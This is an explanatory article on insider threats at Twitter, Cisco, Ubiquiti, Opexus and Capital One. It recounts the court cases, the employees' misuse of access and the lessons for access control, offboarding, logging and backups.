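In November 2014, Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social-media marketing company, asked Abouammo for an urgent meeting and introduced himself as an adviser to a senior member of the royal family. They met outside Twitter's office. About two weeks later Abouammo was in London for a company conference, and Binasaker came from Paris to see him there. Binasaker gave him a luxury watch, and they discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption and incompetence. In January Binasaker emailed Abouammo a dossier on the account, with arguments that its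 owner had broken Saudi law.

The man who asked about @mujtahidd had spent the first six months making requests that Abouammo was supposed to help with, and nothing in that period would have alarmed a manager.

Alzabarah's job gave the Saudi government no reason to contact him. Abouammo later told the FBI that he had introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker and felt bad about it. According to Wu, Almutairi called Alzabarah in February 2015 and had dinner with him three days later, and Alzabarah sent Almutairi his CV. Almutairi posted a photograph of the two of them, commenting that Alzabarah was the only Saudi who worked at Twitter.

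In May, Alzabarah told his wife that he was going to Washington at the request of the prince's office. He spent less than 12 hours in the area and took a taxi from the airport to a house in Virginia that an employee of the Saudi interior ministry was renting. Binasaker was in Washington at the time with a royal delegation. Within a week of flying home, Alzabarah began opening users' accounts.

### The watch, the money and the job

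Binasaker gave Abouammo $300,000 in three equal bank transfers, as well as the watch. The trial judge valued the watch at around $42,000, the price at which Abouammo later advertised it. It may have been worth less second-hand, since Wu found that a consignment shop had offered to sell it for $20,000 and that Abouammo had told other buyers he would accept $25,000.

Abouammo received the first $100,000 in February 2015, in a Lebanese account he had recently opened under his father's name. After he left Twitter, he received a second $100,000 in the same account in July and a third through his consulting business in January 2016. When he thanked Binasaker for the second payment, he asked whether Binasaker needed "anything from Twitter".

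Abouammo said the money was for consulting. He kept following up on verification requests for Saudi ministers after he left Twitter, which may explain part of the money. It does not explain the first transfer, which came while he still worked there, in a month when he opened the @mujtahidd account on four days.

Wu described no transfers to Alzabarah, whose motives appear in notes the FBI found in his Apple account. In one, he wondered whether he could claim part of a reward Saudi Arabia had announced for information preventing terrorist attacks. In another, he complained that others had taken credit for his work, mentioned a problem of his father's that a phone call could solve, and said he wanted a permanent position to secure his family's future. When Twitter promoted him in November 2015, he drafted a message to Binasaker saying he was prouder of his work for him.

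### Three accounts and six thousand

Abouammo accessed few accounts. Twitter's records show that he viewed the details of @mujtahidd on seven days between December 2014 and February 2015. He also viewed King Salman's account and an account that Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official, after Binasaker complained about it.

Alzabarah accessed more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015, according to Wu. He accessed about 5,500 of them on Sunday, 14 June, when he may have run bulk searches of Twitter's internal databases. Binasaker had spoken to him by phone for seven minutes that afternoon. Alzabarah also returned to @mujtahidd on at least nine days and twice accessed the account of a well-known critic who had asylum in Canada. He kept looking up users in July and August while on leave in Saudi Arabia.

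Alzabarah also looked up users who were not dissidents, including one who had posted pictures of a homemade bomb. Saudi police had made emergency requests to Twitter for information about at least 33 of the accounts he looked up. US law lets a provider disclose user data to a government if it believes in good faith that someone's life is in danger, and Twitter granted several of these requests. Twitter's standard reply covered 48 hours of connection records, but Alzabarah could see all recent connections, the user's device and browser, and a log of everything the user had done on the site.

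On Saturday, 6 June, he opened four accounts within half an hour. About five hours later, Binasaker saved a note about the same four users in his own email account. Wu compared the note with Twitter's records of official requests:

| User | What Binasaker's note contained | Official request to Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| User 5 | Probable name and age, internet address, use of an iPhone, time of last login that day | Granted two days earlier |
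| User 6 | Outside Saudi Arabia, travelling between Turkey and Iraq | None |
| User 7 | In Turkey, sharing a Michigan State University account with someone | None |
| User 8 | A Saudi who normally hid his connection, and the address from his one lapse 12 days earlier | Granted a week earlier |

Twitter could not have supplied the login time for User 5 through official channels, because the user logged in after Twitter replied. Twitter gave no official reply about Users 6 and 7. The note is therefore strong evidence that someone with Alzabarah's access was passing on what he saw.

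Investigators found nothing comparable for Abouammo. He and Binasaker used WhatsApp, which encrypts messages, and the FBI did not recover theirs. Abouammo admitted that he had accessed the @mujtahidd account at Binasaker's urging but denied passing anything on. In a December 2022 order, reprinted with the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Abouammo* (2025), the trial judge acknowledged that there was "no direct evidence" that he had passed on information. The judge upheld the verdict because the meetings, emails, lookups and payments followed one another so closely that a jury could reasonably infer that he had.

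### Why those jobs came with private details

Twitter gave its partnership managers an internal tool called Profile Viewer so that they could assess verification requests and complaints about impostors. For example, a manager who received a message from someone claiming to be a minister could use the email address behind the minister's account. But when a manager entered a username, the tool showed the account's recent activity, email address, phone number and IP address together, regardless of which the task required.

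Abouammo's lawyers used this in his defence, arguing that the details appeared whenever anyone opened a profile and that nobody could prove he had looked at them. Wu wrote that neither man's duties required him to see users' private information. Both accounts are partly right, because Abouammo needed a way to judge whether an account was genuine, but a manager could do that with much less information than Profile Viewer displayed.

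Alzabarah's access is harder to explain. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah's job did not involve opening individual accounts. The engineer said he might have had "grandfathered" access to Profile Viewer, a permission left over from earlier rules that no one at Twitter had taken away.

Twitter relied mostly on written rules to protect user data from both men, and such rules do not stop an employee who has decided to break them. Both had signed confidentiality agreements and promised to follow a handbook that classed user data as confidential, and Twitter required staff to report any gift worth more than $100. Yoel Roth, who ran the company's trust and safety department, told the jury that "technical access is not authorization".

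### How an email address exposes an anonymous critic

Twitter let people post under invented names, and many Saudi critics relied on this, but the private details attached to an account can reveal who owns it. A phone number can be traced through the phone company's customer records, which a government can usually demand if the company operates on its territory. An IP address often reveals the city, and the internet provider can match it to a household. An email address may contain the owner's real name or appear beside it elsewhere.

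User 8 shows how little it takes, since a single unprotected login put his address in an official's notes.

An attacker can also use the details to send a user a malicious link. Courthouse News noted in its report on the charges that such information could be used to locate users, an especially troubling possibility after the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018.

### How Twitter found out

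Twitter learned about Alzabarah from outside the company, as Google had learned about Barksdale. In late 2015, Twitter received a warning that Saudi operatives had groomed him to look up critics' accounts. The New York Times revealed the warning in 2018, but the appeals court's summary of the newspaper's article does not identify who gave it.

Twitter already had the evidence, because a program called Guano recorded each time an employee used Profile Viewer. A security manager there later used Guano's logs to trace both men's lookups. Yahoo had detected its engineer's break-ins itself, but Twitter did not confront Alzabarah until more than five months after his busiest day of lookups.

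It did so on 2 December 2015. Alzabarah admitted opening the accounts without authorisation but said he had acted out of curiosity. Twitter put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him from the building at about 4.30 pm. Wu's account of the next hours rests on phone records and on FBI agents who were watching him that evening:

- Within a minute or so he tried to call Almutairi. He later told the office at his apartment block that Twitter had laid him off and that he might face deportation.
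- At 7.18 pm an associate collected him and drove him around the neighbourhood for half an hour, calling Binasaker's Saudi number on the way.
- Calls between the associate, Binasaker, Alzabarah and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles continued until after midnight.
- At about 7 am he boarded a flight with his wife and daughter. They waited more than six hours in Los Angeles for their connection to Saudi Arabia, and he resigned by email from the air.

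Wu did not explain why the agents let him go. They may not have had enough evidence to arrest him, since some of the strongest, such as his notes and Binasaker's, came from searches that needed court approval. Within a month he was using an email address at Binasaker's foundation, where he worked on a team that monitored and manipulated social media for the Saudi government.

On 11 December, Twitter told users whose accounts appeared to have been opened without authorisation that they "may have been targeted by state-sponsored actors". In the notice, the company did not name the state or mention that one of its employees had opened the accounts. On the same day, Binasaker emailed Abouammo and asked him to call as soon as possible, though nobody has established that the notice was the reason.

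### The FBI's visit to Seattle

Abouammo had left Twitter in May 2015 for a job at Amazon in Seattle, partly, he later said, because of "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts. His own lookups did not become public for more than three years. On 20 October 2018, the New York Times published an article about the Saudi campaign against critics on Twitter, including Alzabarah's role. The FBI knew that the article would reveal its investigation and had flown two agents to Seattle the night before. They found Abouammo in his driveway, and he immediately asked whether they had come about the article.

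He talked to the agents for several hours. He described the watch as "plasticky" and worth about $500, and admitted to receiving only one payment of $100,000. He showed them a message containing a receipt for one of the transfers, then deleted the message from his phone in front of them.

When they asked for documents, he offered to fetch an invoice from a computer upstairs and asked them not to follow. About half an hour later, he emailed them a $100,000 consulting invoice. The file's metadata showed that he had created it during that half hour. The invoice also listed his current address, a house built in 2017, although the work was supposedly done in 2015 and 2016. Years later, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had tried him for this invoice in the wrong district, according to the Washington Examiner's *High court sides with ex-Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia secrets* (2026).

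Agents arrested Abouammo on 5 November 2019, the Justice Department (2019) announced, and a grand jury indicted him, Alzabarah and Almutairi two weeks later. The main charge was acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, which applies whether or not an employee's login was valid. Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019) cited the Washington Post as reporting that prosecutors had never before publicly accused Saudi Arabia of running agents in the United States. Twitter welcomed the charges and said it was committed to protecting its users, Fortune (2019) reported.

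### What dissidents say it cost them

Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident, sued Twitter for negligence in October 2019. He claimed that the two employees had given his details to the Saudi government, which used them to send his phone a text message that installed spyware. He also argued that Twitter could have prevented the hack by telling him about the leak, because he would have changed his phone and number and been wary of links.

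The trial court dismissed Abdulaziz's suit because it thought the link between Twitter's conduct and the spyware too weak. In *Omar Abdulaziz v. Twitter, Inc* (2024), all three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel disagreed with that reasoning, but two upheld the dismissal because he had sued too late. California allows two years for such a claim, starting when the victim has reason to suspect wrongdoing. The majority held that Abdulaziz had reason to suspect it by early 2016, given Twitter's notice of December 2015, press coverage of it, a threatening message sent to him and a second notice in February 2016. He denied receiving the December notice, but the majority held that he did not need to have read it.

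Judge Collins dissented, pointing out that the February notice concerned an unrelated software bug and that a warning about outsiders targeting accounts would not lead anyone to suspect Twitter's own staff. In his view, the two-year limit for suing began in October 2018, when the New York Times revealed that an employee was involved. This seems the better reading of the facts. A user who read that "state-sponsored actors" had targeted him would naturally think of hackers and have little reason to sue the company that was warning him. Twitter may have had good reasons to say no more while the FBI was investigating, but its vague notice started the time limit on claims against it. The court refused to rehear the case in December 2024, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Denies Saudi Dissident Rehearing Over Hacked Twitter Account* (2024).

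Ali Al-Ahmed, a Saudi journalist, lost for the same reason. Law Street Media's *Saudi Journalist's Hacking Case Against Twitter Falls Short* reported that the judge accepted that Al-Ahmed could hold Twitter responsible for the hacking of his account, but counted the time to sue from the 2015 notice.

In *Al Sadhan vs Twitter* (Northern District of California, 2024), the family of a man named Al-Sadhan, who ran an anonymous account, alleged that Saudi Arabia had located him through data leaked from Twitter, then kidnapped and tortured him. His sister Areej said that people stalked and harassed her after she spoke out. The court dismissed their claims against X. At Abouammo's sentencing, a witness gave a very similar account of her brother, a Red Cross worker who had mocked the government on Twitter. She testified that the authorities had held him in solitary confinement and tortured him with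 beatings and electric shocks, and that he had since disappeared.

Because judges dismissed these suits before trial, no court has weighed the evidence on whether a particular lookup led to a particular arrest or infection. Such a link is plausible given Binasaker's notes, but the claim rests on the plaintiffs' accounts.

### Peiter Zatko's claims about staff access

Wu wrote in 2019 that Twitter had tightened its controls since December 2015, so that only staff whose duties required user information could access it. Peiter Zatko, who led security at Twitter from November 2020 to January 2022, gave a much worse account of the controls in a complaint he sent to three federal agencies in July 2022. The Washington Post reported the complaint in August, two weeks after the jury convicted Abouammo.

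Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees had access to live production systems and user data. He said all engineers could enter the production environment and no log recorded who did so or what they did there. He called insider threats "virtually unmonitored" and accused the company of tolerating foreign governments' efforts to exploit its staff, including by employing their agents. He also said Twitter had fired him for raising these problems.

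Abouammo cited Zatko's complaint in asking for a new trial, arguing that Twitter had no logs and so could not have reliable records of what he had opened. The judge refused because the logs in evidence came from Guano, which Zatko had not mentioned, and Abouammo's lawyers had used them to show that other employees had also opened @mujtahidd. The judge added that user data remained confidential even if Twitter protected it badly.

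Wu and Zatko may both have been right, because they described different routes to the data. Twitter could have restricted Profile Viewer after 2015 while leaving the underlying production systems open to thousands of engineers. If Zatko was right about the missing logs, an engineer who used those systems to do what Alzabarah did would have left no record to check after a warning.

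## Engineers who deleted or held to ransom the systems they had run, 2018–2025

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh deleted part of Cisco's video-meeting service five months after leaving the company. Nickolas Sharp copied data from the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti and demanded a ransom while he still worked there. Muneeb Akhter began deleting US government databases about five minutes after the contractor Opexus dismissed him.

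Each man used access from his job to attack systems he had worked on. Ubiquiti also had to identify the culprit while he was helping to repair the damage.

### A login that still worked at Cisco

Cisco ran WebEx Teams, a service for video meetings, messages and file sharing, on servers rented from AWS. According to Bradbury's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*, Ramesh worked from August 2016 to April 2018 on a Cisco team that handled automation, data access and logging, and his job gave him access to those servers.

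On 24 September 2018, Ramesh used his own Google Cloud account to run code that deleted 456 of Cisco's virtual machines. These are computers simulated in software, which customers can create or delete remotely. More than 16,000 WebEx Teams accounts went down, some for as long as two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. These figures come from the Justice Department's *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco’s Network* (2020), which summarises his plea agreement.

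Prosecutors did not explain how he could still get into Cisco's systems. Their summary of the plea agreement says only that he entered without Cisco's permission, and the Justice Department's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network* does not explain it either. Digital Forensics Dispatch quotes a reporter who also found no explanation in the court documents.

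Bradbury writes that Ramesh used "his AWS key". This is the most likely explanation, because an access key keeps working after its holder leaves unless someone deletes it. Ramesh may instead have kept a key that belonged to one of his team's programs. Companies are often slow to delete those keys, because deleting one stops any program that relies on it.

Cisco had about five months to find the key. Checking live keys against the current staff list each month would have given the company several chances, provided each key had a named owner.

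Investigators easily traced the deletion. Ramesh launched it from his computer at work, and its search history included questions about deleting Amazon servers. He did nothing to hide his internet address, and he had registered the Google account in his own name and paid for it with his credit card. Prosecutors said they were "perplexed" that someone so intelligent had left such an obvious trail, and he offered no explanation in court.

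Ramesh admitted that he entered the system intentionally and caused the damage recklessly, meaning that he knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. The careless trail he left fits that account, but his searches fit it less well, since someone who looks up how to delete servers presumably intends to delete them. The plea establishes only recklessness about the damage, and nobody has offered a motive. Prosecutors charged him in July 2020, almost 22 months after the outage, and did not say when Cisco had traced it to him.

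### The Ubiquiti engineer who joined the repair team

Court papers call Sharp's employer only "Company-1". SecurityWeek identified it as Ubiquiti and pointed out that prosecutors never named it.

Sharp joined the company as a senior developer in August 2018 and had access to credentials for its servers at AWS and GitHub, where companies store software code. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he repeatedly used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data, according to the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*.

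He took more care than Ramesh to conceal his actions. He connected through Surfshark, a commercial service that hides a user's internet address behind one of its own. He also changed the log retention policies, which set how long a system keeps its records, and renamed session files so that colleagues appeared to be responsible.

By January 2021, Ubiquiti knew about the intrusion and had Sharp on the team responding to it. While in that role, he posed as an outside attacker and sent the company a ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. In exchange, he offered to return the files and reveal a hidden weakness in the company's systems. The offer was worth very little, because he could keep a copy of the files and had got in with his work credentials.

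Ubiquiti refused to pay. Three minutes before the deadline, Sharp sent an employee a link to a public folder of stolen data, according to The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*.

His internet connection had failed one night while he was copying code from GitHub. When it came back, his commands went out from his home IP address instead of Surfshark's, and a log recorded the address, which gave him away. That record survived his changes to the log settings, perhaps because GitHub kept it and Ubiquiti's administrators could not alter it.

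FBI agents searched his home in Portland, Oregon, on 24 March 2021 and seized a laptop he had used for the theft. He lied to them repeatedly. Prosecutors say his last day at Ubiquiti was about 1 April, but do not say whether the company had already cut off his access.

Within days of the search, Sharp contacted the security journalist Brian Krebs. He claimed to be a whistleblower who had worked on the repair, and said that an unknown hacker had gained complete control of Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. News articles followed, and the company's shares fell about 20% on 30 and 31 March, cutting its market value by more than $4 billion. Prosecutors blamed the articles for the fall. The shares might have fallen anyway once investors learned the full extent of the theft, so it is uncertain how much of the loss Sharp's false claims caused.

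Sharp's story was partly true, because someone with administrative access had taken the data and he had worked on the repair. His first-hand knowledge of the breach made him the kind of source reporters hope to hear from. His false claim was about who had taken the data, which an outsider could not check.

At his sentencing in 2023, Sharp argued that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill" that made the network safer. The judge rejected this claim (Bloomberg Law, *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer*, 2023), which is hard to reconcile with Sharp's framing of colleagues and publication of the company's files.

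Sharp was a current employee who needed his credentials for his job, so offboarding could not have prevented any of this. Ubiquiti's weakness was that one engineer could both copy the data and alter the records of the copying. The company then let him work on the response to the theft. It could have kept everyone with those credentials off the response team until it had checked each person, but that might have left few people who understood the systems.

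### How Opexus hired two convicted hackers

Opexus sells software to more than 45 US federal agencies. Its eCASE software manages audits and investigations, and FOIAXpress handles public records requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Some agencies run the software on their own servers, while others, including the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the tax authority (IRS), kept data on Opexus's servers in Ashburn, Virginia.

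Muneeb Akhter and his twin brother Sohaib had pleaded guilty to hacking offences in 2015, and both went to prison. While Muneeb was a contractor for DHS, he broke into a cosmetics company's website and stole thousands of customers' card numbers. Sohaib, who provided computer support at the State Department, abused his privileged access to take passport and visa records of friends, a former employer and a federal agent who was investigating him. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, describes both schemes.

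Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. Its background checks went back seven years, not far enough to reach the convictions. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* noted that a web search for either name would have found them, because the press had covered the case widely. A judge had sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in October 2015, so he was probably still in prison in October 2016, when the period covered by his check began. Asking where he had worked that autumn might have revealed his conviction.

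Opexus said in December 2025 that it had extended its standard background check to ten years. A ten-year check would have covered the brothers' convictions when the company hired them, but not by the time of the announcement, because they had pleaded guilty in June 2015. Opexus also mentioned additional hiring safeguards, which may catch convictions older than ten years.

Opexus eventually asked Sohaib to work with the inspector general of a customer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC required a background check because the role would have given him access to sensitive bank data. Its officials found the convictions and warned Opexus's chief information security officer that the brothers were insider threats. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that his clearances would come through, and kept moving him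 between tasks when they did not.

The brothers had meanwhile been misusing their access. On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a workplace discrimination complaint through the website of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which Opexus maintained. Sohaib found the password with a database query and gave it to his brother, and it was used to open the person's private email account, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

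Well-designed websites store passwords only in a scrambled form that staff cannot read. Sohaib's query returned a readable password, so the EEOC site evidently stored at least some passwords without that protection.

Prosecutors alleged that Muneeb copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network. Many people reuse passwords, and he got into victims' email accounts hundreds of times. He also logged in to airline, hotel and bank accounts, and in several cases changed the contact address to one he controlled. On 1 December 2025, more than nine months after Opexus dismissed him, he allegedly booked a flight with a victim's air miles.

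### The disputed reason for the dismissal

The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) contains charges over both the password and the deletions but gives no reason for the brothers' dismissal. Information Age, an Australian computing magazine, reported that the misuse of the password led Opexus to dismiss both men two weeks later. But the Justice Department said after Sohaib's trial that the company had dismissed them when it discovered his earlier conviction.

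The Justice Department's explanation is much better supported. Opexus told CyberScoop that it decided to dismiss the twins when it learned of their criminal history. That evening, Sohaib wrote to customers that he had lost his job because some of them had judged him unfit to handle their data, which matches the FDIC's warning. Neither the company nor the prosecutors has suggested that Opexus knew about the password before 18 February.

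### The hour after the dismissal

Opexus dismissed the brothers on a video call with its human resources staff on 18 February 2025. The indictment gives the times of what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February, about 4.50 pm | Opexus dismisses both brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account |
| 4.55 pm | Sohaib tries to connect to the network and fails; Muneeb connects and tells his brother |
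| 4.56 pm | Muneeb blocks other users from one agency's database, then deletes it |
| 4.58 pm | He deletes a live DHS database |
| 4.59 pm | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases |
| 5.14 pm | Sohaib predicts a raid; Muneeb promises to clean up |
| 5.44 pm | Muneeb asks the AI tool about clearing the logs of a Windows server |
| 5.52 pm | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
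| 6.22–6.31 pm | Muneeb copies about 1,805 EEOC files from his company laptop to a USB stick |
| 11.16 pm | He creates an archive file on the same laptop |
| 20 February, evening | He tries at least three times to get into a laptop that belongs to DHS |
| 21 February | An accomplice wipes both brothers' company laptops by reinstalling the operating system |
| 24 February | Muneeb drives to Texas |

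A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy in May 2026. Muneeb had pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April, but Sims reported in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that he was writing letters from prison to try to withdraw the plea. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* still listed the plea in July. Both brothers had denied wrongdoing to Bloomberg in 2025.

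Prosecutors could quote the brothers' conversation because the brothers had left Microsoft Teams recording the call as they worked, according to Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026).

The accounts disagree about the scale and speed of the deletions. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated for the lawyers who had advised Opexus's owner, reported more than 30 deleted databases, compared with 96 in the indictment. No source explains the difference, though prosecutors had many more months to count. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict says the deletions took "several hours", while the indictment places them within 56 minutes. The indictment is the better source on timing because it gives precise times.

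Bloomberg also obtained an analysis in which security experts at an affected agency compared the brothers' tactics to those of hackers working for a foreign state. That seems to greatly overstate their skill, since Muneeb had valid access and had to ask an AI tool how to clear the logs. The indictment does not include the tool's replies, so it is unclear how much they helped him.

### What an earlier cut-off would have prevented

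Opexus wrote in its report on the causes that the brothers had kept administrative access during offboarding. It has not explained why someone disabled Sohaib's account at 4.50 pm but left his brother's open. The company told CyberScoop that it had since retrained its human resources staff to follow its procedures, which suggests it already had a rule for this that somebody did not apply.

If Opexus had disabled both accounts just before the call, Muneeb could not have deleted the databases through his own login. There is a strong case for that order, since cutting off access a few minutes early causes only brief confusion, while a few minutes' delay may give staff time to do serious damage. The twins needed particular care because neither could learn of his dismissal without the other finding out.

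Opexus could have acted even earlier, when the FDIC told the company's head of security that both men were insider threats. It could have suspended their access that day and decided about their jobs afterwards. The date of the warning is not public, so it is unclear how long the brothers kept their access after it. Suspending them over a ten-year-old conviction was easier to justify than it might be in an ordinary office job, because they had gone to prison for hacking and were handling government investigators' files.

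Closing the accounts would not have stopped Muneeb from stealing the EEOC files, because they were already on his company laptop and he needed only a USB stick to copy them. Opexus had dismissed the brothers by video, so they still had their laptops when the accomplice wiped them three days later. An employer that dismisses someone remotely has to be able to lock the computer as well as the account.

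In his message to dozens of federal employees that evening, Sohaib claimed that Opexus employed other people without clearances and that everyone reached the databases with the same username and password. He had an obvious grudge, but he had worked there without a clearance himself, and the FBI widened its inquiry to check his claims. If he was right about the shared password, disabling both brothers' accounts might still have left them with a working login.

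### What backups saved

At both Cisco and Opexus, one person could delete a large part of a live service without a colleague's approval. Engineers sometimes need to delete many machines at once, for instance when they replace old servers. But Ramesh had already left Cisco when he deleted 456 machines, and Muneeb had no legitimate reason to delete nearly 100 government databases in an hour.

Cisco restored the service within two weeks. Prosecutors said that the engineer had compromised no customer data, which probably means that nobody saw or copied it. They did not mention backups. The virtual machines ran the WebEx Teams software, and if Cisco stored customers' messages and files elsewhere, its staff mainly had to rebuild the machines. That would explain why the outage cost so much in staff time without any reported loss of customer data.

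Opexus recovered some of its data and lost some permanently, according to its own investigation. It told CyberScoop that it had helped customers restore data. Several agencies told Bloomberg that they had lost all FOIA requests filed over four days from 14 February. The dates suggest that Opexus restored a copy made on or about that day, the Friday before a holiday weekend, and had no later one. If so, daily backups over the weekend would have saved most of the lost requests.

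Muneeb evidently did not destroy every backup. Opexus has not said whether he lacked access to them or did not think of it.

Recovery took time even where a backup survived. The Export-Import Bank said the outage affected every request it received between 18 February and 18 March. In February 2026, a year after the deletions, the chairman of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee (2026) asked Opexus in a letter whether it had recovered the databases and what safeguards had limited mass deletion.

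Backups also don't protect against data theft. Mandiant found that Muneeb's account had copied the 1,805 files, though Opexus may not have known this when it emailed customers that it had no evidence of the brothers taking sensitive information. Prosecutors also accused Muneeb of stealing IRS material that included tax details of at least 450 people and at least 100 confidential reports on weaknesses in how other agencies protected tax data. Opexus could restore its own copy of such a report, but the agency concerned would still have to fix the weaknesses before someone exploited them.

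## The Capital One breach of 2019 and the former Amazon engineer

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a software engineer in Seattle, copied the personal data of 98 million Americans from servers that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. Some writers count the breach among insider cases because she had worked for AWS until 2016. She got in through a mistake in how Capital One had set up the servers, whereas the engineer who deleted Cisco's machines used access that his old employer had forgotten to remove.

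A jury convicted her in 2022, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ordered a new sentence in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025). The figure of 98 million and the counts of entities she broke into and copied data from come from that ruling.

### How she got in

Thompson had been a systems engineer on S3, the AWS service in which customers store files. More than two years after leaving, she wrote a script that checked millions of internet addresses associated with AWS for weaknesses. When it found one, she obtained the login credentials of the customer's machine, saved them and used them to enter the customer's account.

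An outsider could obtain a machine's credentials because of how programs on rented servers log in. A program needs permission to read a company's stored files. Engineers could copy a permanent access key onto every machine, but such keys leak and often still work after they are no longer needed. AWS instead gives each machine a metadata service, which supplies its software with temporary credentials and replaces them frequently. The credentials belong to a role, a named set of permissions that the customer chooses. In 2019 the service gave credentials to any program on the machine without requiring a password, since only software on that machine was supposed to be able to reach it.

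Amazon's cloud servers could get temporary credentials from an internal metadata service. The service required no authentication because only software running on the server was supposed to be able to reach it. In the Capital One breach, a misconfigured web application firewall relayed outside requests to the service, which allowed the attacker, a former Amazon engineer, to obtain credentials.

Capital One had misconfigured its web application firewall, a filter that inspects visitors' requests before passing them to a website. The firewall forwarded Thompson's requests to the metadata service, which answered them as if they came from the firewall itself. Security engineers call this technique server-side request forgery (SSRF), because the attacker gets a server to make a request she could not make directly.

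According to Joel Martini, the FBI agent in charge of the case, Thompson then used three commands (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington, *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, 2019). One obtained credentials for the firewall's role, another listed more than 700 folders in the bank's storage, and the last copied the contents of the folders the role could open.

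Some of those folders held credit card applications, which a firewall has no obvious reason to read. Capital One also told the FBI that the firewall's role did not normally list folders. The rule of least privilege applies to programs as well as people, and if the bank had given the firewall a narrower role, Thompson's stolen credentials would have given access to very little data.

### What she took

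Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 entities and data from at least 30. The numbers differ partly because some credentials did not allow copying data. The victims ranged from a software startup in California to Michigan State University, according to *Clouded Judgment* (Cassidy, 2023), a magazine account of the case and trial.

The Capital One files contained names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories. The bank had encrypted many of the Social Security numbers or replaced them with substitute codes, but Thompson still obtained about 140,000 of them and 80,000 bank account numbers. The court's figure of 98 million covers only Americans, while the 106 million in many news reports also includes people in Canada.

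She also used the stolen credentials to create servers in victims' accounts and mine cryptocurrency on them. She kept the proceeds, about $10,000, while the victims paid for the computing power. She then deleted the evidence of the mining from their logs.

Thompson did not sell or distribute any of the personal data, but the court found that she had looked into ways of profiting from it and had encouraged others to hack vulnerable accounts. Her friends told Johnson and Bajak, who wrote *Alleged Capital One hacker barely bothered to hide* (2019), that she was unemployed and depressed and had hoped the hack would bring her attention, respect and a job. Both accounts may be accurate, since she could have wanted recognition and also considered selling the data.

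### How it came out

Capital One's logs recorded an attempt to reach its data on 12 March 2019 and the copying of files on 22 March, but the bank did not act on either. Thompson had hidden her internet address behind a commercial privacy service and Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to disguise its origin. But on 21 April she saved her commands and the list of folders in a file on GitHub, at an address that included her full name.

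AWS received the first warning in May, when a colleague gave Eric Brandwine, a senior AWS security engineer, a note at a company conference in Seattle. According to the note, an open proxy (a server that forwards other people's requests) at a listed internet address could reach the service that issues credentials. Brandwine sent a photograph of the note to the engineer on call and then, he later testified, forgot about it. The address belonged to Capital One. AWS told the bank, which found nothing it considered worth pursuing.

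Nobody has established who wrote the note. Thompson's lawyers suggested that she might have written it, which would have helped their argument that she wanted to expose a weakness. The trial judge called this "an unproven fact". The note's warning was probably accurate, since the commands from Thompson's file still worked when Capital One ran them two months later.

On 18 June, Thompson sent private Twitter messages to Kat Valentine, a security consultant in California who did not know her. Thompson compared what she had done to strapping on a bomb vest and said she wanted to distribute the bank's data, including Social Security numbers with names and dates of birth. She also sent links to her files. According to Cassidy, Valentine suspected a prank and eventually blocked her. On 4 July a friend pointed Valentine to one of Thompson's public posts. The two looked at the links again and realised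 the data was real.

Valentine hesitated for almost two more weeks before emailing Capital One on 17 July, using the bank's address for reporting security flaws. She sent screenshots of the messages two days later. Capital One confirmed the theft and contacted the FBI, whose agents searched Thompson's house and arrested her on 29 July. They identified her easily because her name was in the file's address and a linked page contained her résumé, which mentioned the job at AWS.

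Discovery therefore took just over four months, and it would have taken longer if Thompson had kept quiet. Google and Twitter also learned of their cases from outside, but they had to pick out a dishonest employee among many people with valid logins. Capital One's task was easier in one respect, because its firewall's role was doing something it never normally did. An automatic alert for that could have caught the theft in March.

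### Capital One's share of the blame and Amazon's

Under what AWS calls the shared responsibility model, AWS protects the data centres, the hardware and the software that runs the cloud, while customers protect what they put there. The customers' part includes setting up their own firewalls and deciding what each role may access.

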